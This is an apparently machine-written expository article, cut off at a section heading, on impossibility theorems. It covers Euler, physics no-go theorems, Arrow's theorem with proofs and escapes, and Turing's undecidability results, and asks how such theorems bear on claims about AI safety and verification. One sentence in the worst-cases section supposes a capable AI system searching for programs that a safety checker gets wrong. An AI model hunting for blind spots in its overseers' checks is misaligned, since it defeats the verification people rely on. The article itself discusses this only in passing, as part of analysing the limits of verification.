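# Arrow's impossibility theorem and Turing's halting result as precedents for limits on artificial intelligence

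## What an impossibility theorem proves, and how one is carried over to AI

An impossibility theorem proves that nothing of a stated kind can meet a stated list of conditions. Some writers prefer "limit theorem", and physicists usually say "no-go theorem". People now regularly cite two of these theorems, Arrow's from economics and Turing's halting result from the theory of computing, to argue that nobody can contain a very capable AI system, verify that it is safe, align it with everyone at once, or keep it from making mistakes.

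In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about aggregation rules, which are functions that turn several people's rankings of some options into one collective ranking. He proved that with three or more options, no such rule meets all of a handful of conditions that each look reasonable. The mathematician Alan Turing described a simple abstract computer in 1936 and proved that no algorithm can settle certain yes-or-no questions about every program. The best known is whether a given program will ever halt. Computer scientists call this problem undecidable, which means that no algorithm stops with the right answer in every case.

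Alignment means making an AI system act on the intentions or values of the people it should serve, but *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) defines it as a property of a group of systems in which each member does at least as well by working together as it would if some of them acted out of self-interest. A theorem about alignment in one sense need not hold in the other.

### Setting, conditions, proof

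The parts of an impossibility theorem are easiest to see in a simple example. Königsberg lay on both banks of a river and on two islands in it, and seven bridges linked the four pieces of land. A popular puzzle asked for a walk that crosses every bridge exactly once. According to *Maths in a minute*, from the magazine Plus, many people claimed to have found one, but nobody could repeat it when asked. In 1736 Leonhard Euler proved that no such walk exists.

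Euler reduced the map to four points for the pieces of land and seven lines for the bridges. Each time a walk passes through a piece of land, it uses two bridges, one to arrive and one to leave. If a walk crosses every bridge exactly once, any piece of land with an odd number of bridges must therefore be its start or its end, so there can be at most two of them. In Königsberg all four pieces had an odd number, five for one island and three for each of the others.

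The formal setting here is the diagram of points and lines. The conditions are that the walker crosses every bridge, crosses none of them twice, and has exactly these seven bridges. The proof is the counting argument, which shows that the conditions cannot all hold. It does not show what happens if one is dropped. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *The Seven Bridges of Königsberg* illustrates three ways out: cross one bridge twice, build an eighth, or remove two, as bombs did in the Second World War. A walker with a rowing boat could meet all the conditions, but this solution falls outside the formal setting because Euler's diagram has no lines for boats.

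*Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?* (Lipton, 2009) collects similar cases. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that nobody can divide an arbitrary angle into three equal parts with only a straightedge and compass. The proof is correct, but two marks on the straightedge make the division possible. Lipton also recalls an early twentieth-century paper (he has lost the reference) with a careful proof that no chemical rocket could reach orbit. Its physics was right, but it assumed that a rocket's mass stays constant, and a rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel. Lipton advises anyone who meets a proof that no method of type X can solve a problem to look hard at methods outside X.

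### Which condition to give up

Physicists have argued about how to interpret impossibility theorems since the 1930s, and philosophers of science have written about those arguments. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026), a review of recent work, defines a no-go theorem as a formal argument that a set of physically motivated assumptions conflicts with certain predictions of a theory. Physicists must then abandon at least one of the assumptions, but the theorem does not determine which.

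Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, lists the elements of such a theorem: a goal, a framework in which to pose the question, a set of physical assumptions, the mathematical structures that represent those assumptions, and sometimes a background assumption that everyone already accepts. The theorem derives a contradiction from these elements together. Logic alone does not determine which element to drop, and two scientists who want the goal for different reasons may reasonably drop different ones.

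His main example is a theorem that Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved in 1967. Physicists wanted to combine the symmetries of space and time with "internal" symmetries, which relate different kinds of particle. Coleman and Mandula listed five conditions and showed that under them the two types of symmetry can coexist but not mix. Work on the problem mostly stopped. Then, in the early 1970s, three groups with different aims mixed them in what physicists now call supersymmetry. None of the original papers mentioned the theorem. The 1967 proof had also assumed, without listing it as a condition, that symmetries must form an ordinary Lie algebra, the standard structure for describing them. The three groups had used a more general kind of algebra.

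In an older case, the dispute was over the step from the formal result to the informal conclusion. In 1932 John von Neumann claimed to have proved that nobody could complete quantum mechanics with "hidden variables", facts about a system that the theory leaves out. Grete Hermann objected within a few years that his assumptions already contained the conclusion. Other physicists still called the proof decisive in 1963. In 1966 John Bell showed that it does not justify von Neumann's conclusion, but in 2010 Jeffrey Bub argued that Bell had misconstrued the original claim.

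Dardashti concludes that a no-go theorem is best understood at first as a "go theorem", which shows the assumptions that someone might try to change. This is a little too optimistic if read as a promise that a way out exists, because he grants that a way out can lead to another no-go theorem or to consequences nobody can accept. The original impossibility then looks stronger than before.

Dardashti also contrasts physics with mathematics, where people seldom disagree about what a theorem implies. Arrow's and Turing's theorems are mathematics, and nobody seriously disputes the proofs. But applying them to AI requires representing real systems and real people in a formal setting, which brings back all the trouble Dardashti describes. The trouble differs between the two theorems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) notes that Arrow called his conditions "value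 judgments", so giving one up means deciding to want something else. Turing's setting is a model of what any mechanical procedure can do, which doesn't depend on what we want, though we can still ask the machine an easier question.

### Four ways to carry a theorem over

An old theorem can support a claim about AI by direct application, by reduction, by reuse of its proof method, or by analogy. This is a working distinction, but it helps in judging any argument from Arrow or Turing to AI, because the person making the argument must show something different in each case.

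Direct application means using the theorem on an AI system that meets all of its conditions. The conclusion then holds for the system without further argument, just as Euler's theorem held for Königsberg because his diagram left out nothing that mattered to a person on foot. But one has to check the setting as well as every condition. Susan Hurley's objection to one use of Arrow's theorem shows how direct application can fail. In that use, moral values take the place of voters, each value ranks the available actions, and a person has to combine the rankings. Arrow requires a rule that can handle any combination of rankings, which makes sense for voters, who might have had other preferences. Hurley pointed out that a moral value ranks the same actions in only one way and cannot "change its mind", so there is no reason to require a rule that handles other combinations.

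Turing's machine has an endless tape for memory and unlimited time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that this makes the negative results strong, because if even such a machine cannot compute something, no computer that anyone could build will do it. Extending the results to every computing agent also requires Turing's thesis, as Tamburrini (1998), in *Turing machines*, makes explicit. The thesis, which most computer scientists accept, is that his machines capture everything a step-by-step procedure can calculate. However, the idealization strengthens the result only for the machine that gives the answers. The programs it is asked about also have endless tapes, and real programs do not, so anyone who applies the theorem to checking real AI systems must show that the difference is harmless. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical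 Perspective*, makes a related point about quantum physics, where some striking no-go theorems lose their force once the question is about systems that people can build.

A reduction is a computable translation of one problem into another, so that solving the second would solve the first. In 1947 Emil Post used one to show that if an algorithm could solve the word problem for semigroups, a problem in algebra, then an algorithm could also decide whether any given Turing machine will ever print a given symbol. Turing had already proved that no algorithm can decide this, so none can solve the word problem either. For a claim about AI, the translation has to work for every program and lead to the question people care about. The second requirement is easy to miss. The translation may produce very odd AI systems with arbitrary programs embedded in them, and the result then shows only that no checker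 can handle every system, including those.

When a proof method is reused, somebody proves a new theorem about AI with its own setting and conditions, borrowing the technique but not relying on the old theorem as a premise. Brcic and Yampolskiy find that most of the results in the family to which Turing's belongs combine the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") with Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, which builds an object that differs from every entry on a list. Sjoerd Zwart and Maarten Franssen argued in 2007 that Arrow's theorem does not apply to the problem of ranking false scientific theories by their closeness to the truth, and then used a theorem inspired by Arrow's to argue that no good ranking exists anyway. A reader has to examine the conditions of such a theorem from scratch, because the fame of the original theorem is no evidence for them.

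Analogy means citing a theorem as a comparison without showing that its conditions hold or that its proof carries over. A good analogy can suggest where to look. Experimenters had found that people's preferences between pairs of options are often circular, and in 1954 Kenneth May explained this by comparing one person who weighs several criteria with an electorate that votes on each pair. The comparison was useful because it specified that the person picks whichever option wins on more criteria. Other comparisons have less support. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor refute. So many people have drawn lessons from this for other subjects that Torkel Franzén wrote a book about which ones follow. In its introduction, which *Response / critical review of Franzen's Gödel book* quotes, he calls many references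 to the theorem outside formal logic "rather obviously nonsensical".

The old theorem gives the strongest support in a direct application, where it proves the claim about AI by itself. In a reduction, the proof also needs a translation between the original problem and the AI problem. In an analogy, the theorem proves nothing about AI. A claim with stronger support is not necessarily more interesting. A new theorem about realistic AI systems, proved with a borrowed method, can matter more than a flawless application to systems that nobody would build.

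### Worst cases

Arrow and Turing each showed that a certain kind of method must fail in at least one possible case. This is a worst-case claim, and it leaves open how common such cases are.

Majority voting illustrates the difference between proving that a failure can happen and knowing how often it does. When three voters each rank three options without ties, majorities sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, and it leaves no collective ranking. Of the 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible combinations of rankings, 12 produce a cycle, and majority voting gives a ranking in the other 204. How often real voters' rankings form one of those 12 combinations has to be determined by observation.

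Lipton observes that it is quite easy to see that most real programs halt. For example, a program whose only loops have fixed bounds must halt. When he considers whether the halting problem is impossible, he answers "yes in general, but perhaps not in most examples that we care about", and then adds a second "perhaps".

The hard cases still matter, as a mathematician who works on tilings pointed out in a comment under Lipton's post. Whether a set of shapes can tile the plane is undecidable, though for most sets the answer is obvious. But undecidability also meant that strange sets had to exist, and people later found shapes that tile the plane only in patterns that never repeat.

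Bad cases also matter for safety because someone may look for them. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that work on safety seeks worst-case guarantees and models the problem as a game against an ideal adversary. If an attacker or a capable AI system can search for the one program that a checker gets wrong, the rarity of such programs is little comfort. Still, Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude only that results of Turing's type rule out "100%-guarantees" for security. All of these results are compatible with a method that works nearly always, or on every system that its users agree to build.

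### Limits on doing, knowing and asking

Claims about the limits of AI also differ in whether they concern AI systems or the people checking them. If no algorithm can answer a question for every program, then no AI system that runs as a program can either, which limits what AI can do. The same theorem limits what people can know about an AI system when they check it with software, since their tools are algorithms too. A system can be harmless even if no general method can certify that it is.

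Applied to AI, Arrow's theorem limits what people can ask of a system, because no machine or parliament, however capable, can produce a collective ranking that meets all of his conditions. *Impossibility theorems in AI*, a short list of results on the web, includes Arrow's theorem alongside "unpredictability", the claim that people cannot precisely and consistently predict what an intelligent system will do even if they know its goals. Both may be true, but they call for different responses. People might deal with unpredictability by building simpler systems or watching them more closely, whereas the only response to Arrow's theorem is to ask for a ranking that meets fewer or weaker conditions.

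Arguments about AI risk sometimes move from one of these limits to another without justification. Even if nobody can verify every program, a particular AI system may do no harm, and it may even be possible to verify that system. Concluding otherwise requires a further premise about the system itself, which neither Arrow's theorem nor Turing's result provides.

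## What Arrow proved, and the ways around it

Ruth, Sam and Tom have to rank three options. From best to worst, Ruth's order is A, B, C, Sam's is B, C, A, and Tom's is C, A, B. They vote on the options two at a time. A beats B because Ruth and Tom prefer it, B beats C because Ruth and Sam do, and C beats A because Sam and Tom do. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

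The Marquis de Condorcet published this puzzle in 1785. Most people who worked on such problems before Arrow, from Jean-Charles de Borda in 1781 to Duncan Black in 1948, studied how particular voting rules behaved. Arrow instead wrote down the properties he wanted and asked which rules have them.

### The conditions

Arrow's setting has at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two. Each voter ranks all the options and may put some of them level. A profile is a full set of rankings, one per voter. In the form that has been standard since the second edition of Arrow's book in 1963, the theorem is that no aggregation rule meets all five of these conditions:

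- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile.
- Collective ranking: the result is always complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, it puts one above the other or puts them level. It is transitive if, whenever x is at least as high as y and y is at least as high as z, x is at least as high as z.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
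- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): if every voter orders x and y the same way in two profiles, the collective ranking also orders x and y the same way in both.
- No dictator: there is no voter whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows on every pair of options, whatever the other voters want.

Unrestricted domain requires the rule to turn every possible profile into a ranking. Three options can be ranked in 13 ways if ties count, so three voters can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles. Majority voting on pairs meets all the other conditions, but it produces a cycle in some profiles. With only two options, no cycle can form, and majority voting meets all five conditions.

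The 1951 version had no Pareto condition. Instead, Arrow required that an option never fall in the collective ranking because some voters raised it in theirs, and that voters be able to change the collective order of any pair of options. Together with IIA, these two requirements imply weak Pareto, so the 1963 theorem assumes less on this point. In 1951 Arrow also required the rule to handle every combination of rankings for only some three of the options. Julian Blau showed in 1957 that this was too weak when there are more than three options, because the proof then yields a dictator only over those three. In *A Note on the General Possibility Theorem of the Social Welfare Function*, Murakami (1961) accepted the criticism but objected that Blau's repaired theorem used far stronger assumptions and so lost much of its practical significance. He argued that the essence of Arrow's result survived.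 The 1963 edition closed the gap by requiring the rule to handle every profile.

### Finding the dictator

Arrow first proved that some voter can decide one pair of options against everybody else, and then that this voter is a dictator. Geanakoplos (2005), in *Three brief proofs of Arrow’s Impossibility Theorem*, shortened the argument by looking for a voter who can move an option from the bottom of the collective ranking to the top. He assumed a rule that meets the first four conditions and found a dictator in four steps.

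1. Choose any option b, and take a profile in which every voter puts b either first or last. The collective ranking must then also put b first or last, even if the voters split down the middle. Suppose it did not. Then there would be two other options, a and c, with a at least as high as b and b at least as high as c. Now let every voter put c above a without moving b. Because b sits at one end of everyone's ranking, nobody's order of a and b changes, and nobody's order of b and c does either. By IIA, a is still at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c. By transitivity, a is at least as high as c. But every voter now prefers c to a, so weak Pareto puts c above a, which is a contradiction.

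2. Start again with a profile in which every voter puts b last. By weak Pareto, b is last in the collective ranking too. Go through the voters one at a time and let each of them move b from last place to first. When they have all done so, weak Pareto puts b first. Somewhere along the way, then, there was a first voter whose move lifted b off the bottom. Since b has to be at one end or the other, her move took it straight to the top. Call her the pivot. (An infinite electorate need not contain such a voter, and there the theorem fails.)

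3. The pivot decides every pair that does not include b. Take two such options, a and c, and suppose that she prefers a to c. The proof compares a test profile with the profiles on either side of her move:

| Profile | Voters who moved b before her | The pivot | Voters after her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before her move | b first | b last | b last |
| Just after her move | b first | b first | b last |
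| Test profile | b first | a above b, b above c | b last |

In the test profile, everyone except the pivot may order a and c however they like. Every voter orders a and b as they did just before the pivot's move, when b was at the bottom of the collective ranking, so a is collectively above b. Every voter orders b and c as they did just after the move, when b was at the top, so b is collectively above c. By transitivity, a is collectively above c. This holds however the other voters order a and c, and by IIA the position of b can't affect it. The collective ranking therefore puts a above c whenever the pivot prefers a to c.

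4. That leaves the pairs that include b, such as a and b. Run the whole argument again with a third option, c, in the role of b. It produces a voter who decides every pair without c in it, and a and b are such a pair. But the pivot's move in step 2 reversed the collective order of a and b while everybody else stood still, so this voter can only be the pivot. She is a dictator.

The proof relies mainly on IIA and transitivity. It uses IIA to extend a result about one pair from one profile to another, then uses transitivity to combine results from different profiles.

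Another proof uses Condorcet's cycle directly. A group is decisive if the collective ranking follows it whenever its members agree on a pair. Weak Pareto makes the whole electorate decisive. Any decisive group of two or more voters can be split into two parts. Suppose one part ranks the options A, B, C, the other ranks them C, A, B, and everybody outside the group ranks them B, C, A. The whole group prefers A to B, so the collective ranking puts A above B. If it also puts A above C, the first part has won that pair against everyone else. If not, C is at least as high as A and therefore above B, so the second part has won C over B against everyone else. Weak Pareto and IIA imply that a group that can win one pair in this way is decisive on every pair. Every decisive group of two or more therefore contains a smaller decisive group, and the split can be repeated until a single decisive voter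 is left.

### Five voters and the Borda count

The Borda count gives each option points for its place in every voter's ranking and adds them up. With three options, a first place is worth two points, a second place one and a last place zero. Suppose three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the three A, B, C voters | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Points from the two B, C, A voters | 0 | 4 | 2 |
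| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

In head-to-head votes, A beats both B and C by three votes to two, but the Borda count puts B first. If the organisers remove C and count again, with one point for a first place, A wins by three to two. The winner changes even though C had no chance of winning and no voter changed their mind about A and B.

People often use examples like this to explain IIA, but Arrow's condition is slightly different, because he keeps the list of options fixed and varies the rankings. His condition is violated if C stays on the ballot and the two voters who like B best move C from second place to last. The scores are then 8 for A, 7 for B and 0 for C, so A has overtaken B even though all five voters order A and B as they did before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces some of the confusion to Arrow himself, who motivated the condition with a candidate who dies after the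 votes are in. That death changes the list of people who can take office, but not anyone's preferences.

Giving up IIA is the obvious way around the theorem for anyone who favors the Borda count, and there is a decent case for it. Arrow argued in 1963 that people's preferences about unavailable options cannot be observed, so a rule should not depend on them. But IIA also excludes information about available options. Gerry Mackie gives the example of the 2000 American presidential election. It seems right that the collective ranking of Bush and Gore should not depend on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, but IIA also prevents it from depending on what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. Marc Fleurbaey objects that IIA excludes information needed to judge fairness. A division of fruit between two people is free of envy if neither would rather have the other's basket. Checking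 this requires knowing how they rank the division against the same one with the baskets swapped. When a rule compares the original division with some other division, the swapped one is a third option, so IIA does not allow the rule to use that information.

Giving up IIA lets voters exploit the extra information by misreporting their rankings. Suppose the two voters in the example really rank B, A, C. If everyone is honest, A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two pretend to prefer C to A, A's score falls back to 6 and B, their favourite, wins with 7. Borda reportedly replied that he had designed his scheme for honest people. Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, who had proposed the same method centuries earlier, recommended that voters first swear to tell the truth and strip themselves of all sins.

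Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 each proved a theorem about voting rules that accept any rankings from the voters and pick a single winner without using chance. If at least three options can win under such a rule, then either one voter always gets her favorite of those options, or there is a profile of rankings in which some voter gets a result she prefers by misreporting her own. Like Arrow's theorem, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is a worst-case claim, and it does not show whether a voter would know enough about the other ballots to exploit such a profile.

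### Ruling out some rankings

Black found a way around the problem in 1948, before Arrow had published it. If a committee is deciding how much to spend on a bridge, each member might have a favourite amount and like other amounts less the further they are from it, in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. If everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line, here from cheap to expensive, and the number of voters is odd, majority voting always gives a ranking with the median voter's favourite at the top. The median voter is the one with as many favourites on one side of hers as on the other.

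The median voter's favourite amount beats any smaller amount because she and everyone whose favourite is larger prefer it, and together they are a majority. It beats any larger amount by the same argument.

Condorcet's cycle cannot arise when everyone's preferences are single-peaked. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no arrangement of A, B and C along a line makes the preferences in the cycle single-peaked. If preferences are single-peaked, the middle option is never anyone's last choice, but in the cycle every option is somebody's last choice.

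With an even number of voters, ties can still make the majority ranking inconsistent. Suppose one voter ranks C, A, B and another ranks B, C, A. Both rankings are single-peaked along the line B, C, A. Then A ties with B, and B ties with C, but both voters prefer C to A. Hervé Moulin's solution was to add a "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking, which makes the number of voters odd.

This escape depends on the voters' preferences, which no designer of a rule can guarantee. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) reports that he and Prasanta Pattanaik found the exact conditions under which majority decisions are consistent. These conditions are weaker than Black's, but many actual situations would still violate them. Dividing a cake is the standard example. However Ruth, Sam and Tom divide it, one of them has a piece that the other two could take and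 share, so a majority always prefers some other division. Discussion may help in other cases. Christian List and colleagues presented evidence in 2013 that deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to being single-peaked, even when they still disagree about what is best.

### Asking for more than rankings

A ranking shows that Ruth prefers A to B, but not how much she would lose if B won, or whether Tom would lose more if A won. Arrow excluded such information on purpose. Like most economists of the 1940s, he thought that comparing one person's satisfaction with another's was meaningless.

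Measuring how strongly each person feels is not enough by itself to avoid Arrow's result. Suppose Ruth gives A ten points and B none, and Tom gives B twenty and A none. B has the higher total. But if their points have no common unit, Ruth can multiply all her numbers by a hundred without changing the preferences they represent, and then A has the higher total. Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility still holds in full as long as people's utilities cannot be compared.

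Arrow's impossibility disappears once people's utilities can be compared, even roughly. If utility is measured in the same unit for everyone, a rule can rank options by total utility, as utilitarians want. If people can judge only who is worse off than whom, and not by how much, a rule can rank options by how well off the worst-off person is under each. Both rules meet Arrow's conditions once those are restated for utilities.

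The difficulty is finding a basis for the comparisons. The economist Lionel Robbins objected in 1938 that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". Sen replies that rough comparisons are often enough, since hardly anyone doubts that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. That seems right for extreme cases, but policy disputes are seldom so lopsided. Sen also warns against relying on reports of satisfaction, because people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to want little. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, shows formally that even when both the levels and the differences of people's utilities can be compared, the rules that remain must ignore a range of questions about distribution.

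Grades require less than utilities. Voters mark each option as, say, good, acceptable or terrible, and the rule ranks the options by their median grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that with an odd number of voters, this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki built a more refined voting method, majority judgment, on the same idea. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem does not cover voting by grades. But voters have to mean the same thing by each grade. If their thresholds may differ widely, a set of grades contains no more information than a set of rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

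### Settling for less than a ranking

Another option is to weaken transitivity by requiring it only of strict collective preferences and letting ties behave irregularly, as they did for the two voters above. Sen showed that such rules can meet all of Arrow's other conditions. Gibbard then showed that under every such rule there is a group of voters, possibly just one, who can put x above y in the collective ranking if they all prefer x, and each of whom can veto that ranking by preferring y. If the group includes everybody, nobody has special power, but most options tie because a single objection is enough to stop one from being ranked above another.

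An election only needs a winner, so one might give up the ranking. A rule could elect the option that beats every other in pairwise votes, if there is one, and use a tie-break when there is a cycle. But choices from different sets of options may then be inconsistent with one another. If Ruth, Sam and Tom first vote on A against B and then put the winner against C, they end up with C. If they start with B against C, they get A, and if they start with A against C, they get B, so whoever sets the agenda picks the winner. A rule that considers all three options at once avoids this weakness, but whichever option it elects, two of the three voters prefer the same other option. Impossibility theorems also apply to rules that don't produce a ranking. Gibbard–Satterthwaite is a theorem about choosing winners, and Sen notes that he proved a close counterpart of Arrow's theorem without requiring collective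 choices to be consistent with one another.

Dropping weak Pareto helps very little. Robert Wilson showed in 1972 that every remaining rule either follows one person's preferences, reverses one person's preferences, or prevents some option from ever ranking above some other, whatever the voters want.

### Drawing lots

The voting rules Arrow considered don't involve chance. Suppose instead that officials draw one ballot at random and adopt that voter's ranking. The result is always a proper ranking, and it respects any preference that everyone shares. The probability that A finishes above B depends only on how the voters order A and B, which is a natural version of IIA for lotteries. No voter is sure to get her way. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it alone determines the ranking.

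The draw still ignores all ballots but one. If 99 voters want A and one wants B, B wins one time in a hundred. The method is also bad at compromise, since an option that everyone ranks second, behind different favourites, never wins. Gibbard proved in 1977 that these flaws are hard to avoid. Suppose there are three or more options, and a lottery never rewards lying and never picks an option that every voter ranks below the same alternative. The lottery must then amount to drawing a ballot, though some voters' ballots may be more likely to be drawn than others.

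### How often majorities cycle

If every ranking without ties is equally likely for each voter, three voters have a 5.6 per cent chance of producing a cycle over three options. As the number of voters grows, the figure rises towards

1/4 − (3/2π) · arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088,

or about 9 per cent. With five options and many voters, there is no option that beats all the others about a quarter of the time.

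These numbers describe an unusual population, in which voters rank the options at random. A large electorate of this kind is almost evenly divided on every pair, so chance can easily produce a cycle of majorities. If voters instead come from a population in which a slight majority prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, a larger electorate reproduces those majorities more reliably, and the chance of a cycle falls towards zero as the electorate grows.

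Evidence from real votes used to be thin. Van Deemen (2014) reviewed it in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* and concluded that how much the paradox matters in practice was still unsettled. Barbaro and Kurella have since examined 253 electoral polls from 59 countries in *On the Prevalence of Condorcet's Paradox*. They found a single cycle in an earlier version of the study, but report no robust evidence of any in the published version.

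That is strong evidence about elections to public office, where voters tend to agree on how the candidates line up from left to right, but much weaker evidence about disputes over who gets what. Those disputes look more like the cake example, where majority rule fails no matter how many elections are free of cycles.

### What the theorem does not imply

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that Arrow's theorem makes the idea of democracy as government by the will of the people incoherent. He was right if "the will of the people" means a single ranking that some rule can derive from any set of individual rankings while meeting all of Arrow's conditions, because no such rule exists. But this is a demanding idea of democracy. People can value elections because they remove bad governments peacefully or give everyone an equal vote, neither of which requires a collective ranking.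 Riker himself defended elections as a way to remove officials.

The word "dictator" is also misleading. In Arrow's sense, a dictator is someone whose strict preferences always match the collective ranking, and such a person need not have any power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a committee of three whose member Zelig always adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest to him. Zelig and that neighbor always form a majority, so under majority voting he counts as a dictator, although he only follows. The example depends on a restricted set of profiles. When the rule must handle every profile, a dictator gets her way even when everyone else disagrees, which is closer to the ordinary meaning.

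Sen thinks some economists were wrong to see the many impossibility results after 1951 as a sign that the whole subject of collective choice had failed. A theorist singles out one voting rule by adding conditions until only that rule satisfies them all, and one more condition may then leave none. Impossibility results will therefore turn up close to any successful argument for a particular rule. The important question is whether the conditions are reasonable.

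The theorem also does not imply that all rules are equally bad. Arrow remarked that most systems do not work badly all the time. Suppose 40 voters rank C, B, A, 35 rank A, B, C, and 25 rank B, A, C. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, puts C first with 40 votes, A second with 35 and B last with 25. In pairwise votes, B beats A by 65 to 35 and C by 60 to 40, and A beats C by 60 to 40, so the majority ranking is B, A, C, the exact reverse of the plurality ranking. This profile has no cycle. It is single-peaked along the line A, B, C, and pairwise majority voting meets Arrow's conditions on all such profiles when the number of voters is odd. Plurality voting can violate IIA even on those profiles.

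## What Turing proved, and Rice's extension of it

Turing wanted to prove that no method exists for a certain task, but in 1936 mathematicians had not yet agreed on what a method is. Arrow, by contrast, could define an aggregation rule in one line because mathematicians already knew what a function was.

The task came from David Hilbert, who with Wilhelm Ackermann asked in 1928 for a procedure that would determine whether any given formula of symbolic logic is provable. Mathematicians still call this the *Entscheidungsproblem*, German for "decision problem". Since axioms and a conjecture can be written together as one formula, such a procedure would have turned much of mathematics into calculation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to The Church-Turing Thesis*, Hilbert and Ackermann thought that a solution for a rich enough logic would settle, at least in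 principle, whether any mathematical proposition is provable. Turing's mentor Max Newman compared such a procedure to the philosophers' stone.

One example would be enough to prove that such a procedure exists, but to prove that none exists, Turing had to rule out every possible procedure, including those nobody had thought of.

### Machines that follow a table

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, started from a person who calculates with pencil and paper. He treated the paper as a long strip of squares with one symbol in each. The person can see only a few squares at a time. Nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number, for example, and comparing them digit by digit takes a series of smaller steps. The person also has only a finite number of symbols and "states of mind", because with infinitely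 many of either, some would be too similar to tell apart. Turing concluded that every calculation breaks down into steps in which the person changes a symbol or looks at a nearby square, and perhaps changes their state of mind. What they do next depends only on the symbols in view and their current state of mind.

A Turing machine performs steps of this kind and no others. It has a tape of squares, scans one square at a time, and is always in one of a finite number of states. A table of instructions determines, for each state and each scanned symbol, what the machine prints, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state comes next. Two lines are enough for a machine that prints 010101… for ever on a blank tape:

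| State | Prints | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | right | B |
| B | 1 | right | A |

Turing's own first example prints the same digits with four states, because he left every other square free for rough notes.

Turing's thesis that his machines can carry out every step-by-step method is now usually called the Church–Turing thesis. It is not a theorem, because the everyday idea of a "method" is not a mathematical object, and Turing admitted that all arguments for it are "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". The best evidence for it is that different formal definitions of a method agree. Alonzo Church had proposed one shortly before, based on rules for rewriting formulas, and Turing outlined a proof in an appendix to his paper that the two definitions are equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* warns that people now use the same name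 for much looser claims about physics or the mind. The proofs below are about Turing machines and do not need the thesis.

A table of instructions is a finite text, so Turing could turn it into a number by replacing each letter with a digit. His four-state example becomes a 47-digit number. One machine's table can therefore go on another machine's tape, and Turing used this to design a universal machine, which can do the work of any other. It starts with the table of some machine M on its tape and prints the digits that M would print. It keeps a record of M's tape, its state and the square it is scanning. For each step, the universal machine finds the instruction in the table that matches M's current state and symbol, then writes an updated record. An ordinary computer does much the same when it runs a program from its memory.

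### What the 1936 paper proved

Turing was interested in machines that print the digits of numbers such as π, so a machine did its job only if it went on printing digits for ever. He called such a machine "circle-free", and any machine that prints only finitely many digits "circular". The names are misleading, because a circular machine need not go round in a circle. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, imagine a program that prints a digit each time it finds another pair of twin primes, which are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many such pairs. If there are only finitely many, the program is circular in Turing's sense, even though it keeps searching through larger and larger numbers.

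Turing first proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it is circle-free, meaning that it prints digits forever. Suppose such a tester existed. Turing used it to build a machine, H, which goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and uses the tester to find those that describe circle-free machines. H prints the first digit of the first such machine, the second digit of the second, and so on. The tester always answers, and a circle-free machine always reaches the digit that H needs, so H prints digits forever and is circle-free. H must therefore eventually reach its own number. Say it is the thirteenth circle-free machine. To print its thirteenth digit, H must first compute the thirteenth digit that H prints, so it starts the same calculation again inside the first one, then again inside that, and never prints another digit. So H is not circle-free, which is a contradiction.

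He then proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it ever prints a 0. Suppose again that there is a tester. For any machine M, let M₁ be a copy that prints some other symbol in place of M's first 0, let M₂ be a copy that does this for the first two, and so on. A machine G can then test M, M₁, M₂ and so on in turn, printing a 0 only if it finds one that never prints a 0. If M prints infinitely many 0s, so does every copy, and G never prints a 0. If M prints only five, M₅ prints none, and G prints a 0 when it reaches M₅. Testing G therefore shows whether M prints infinitely many 0s. The same method works for 1s, and the two answers together show whether M is circle-free, which no machine can determine.

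Turing used this result to answer Hilbert's question. For each machine M, he wrote a formula of logic that describes M's table and asserts that M prints a 0 at some stage. If M does print a 0, the formula is provable, because a proof can follow M's steps up to that point. Conversely, if the formula is provable, it is true, so M prints a 0. A procedure that determined which formulas are provable would therefore also determine which machines print a 0, which Turing had shown to be impossible. Church had reached the same conclusion about provability earlier in 1936. Turing pointed out that his result is quite different from Gödel's theorem, which is about statements that a particular system can neither prove nor refute.

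### The halting problem and its proof

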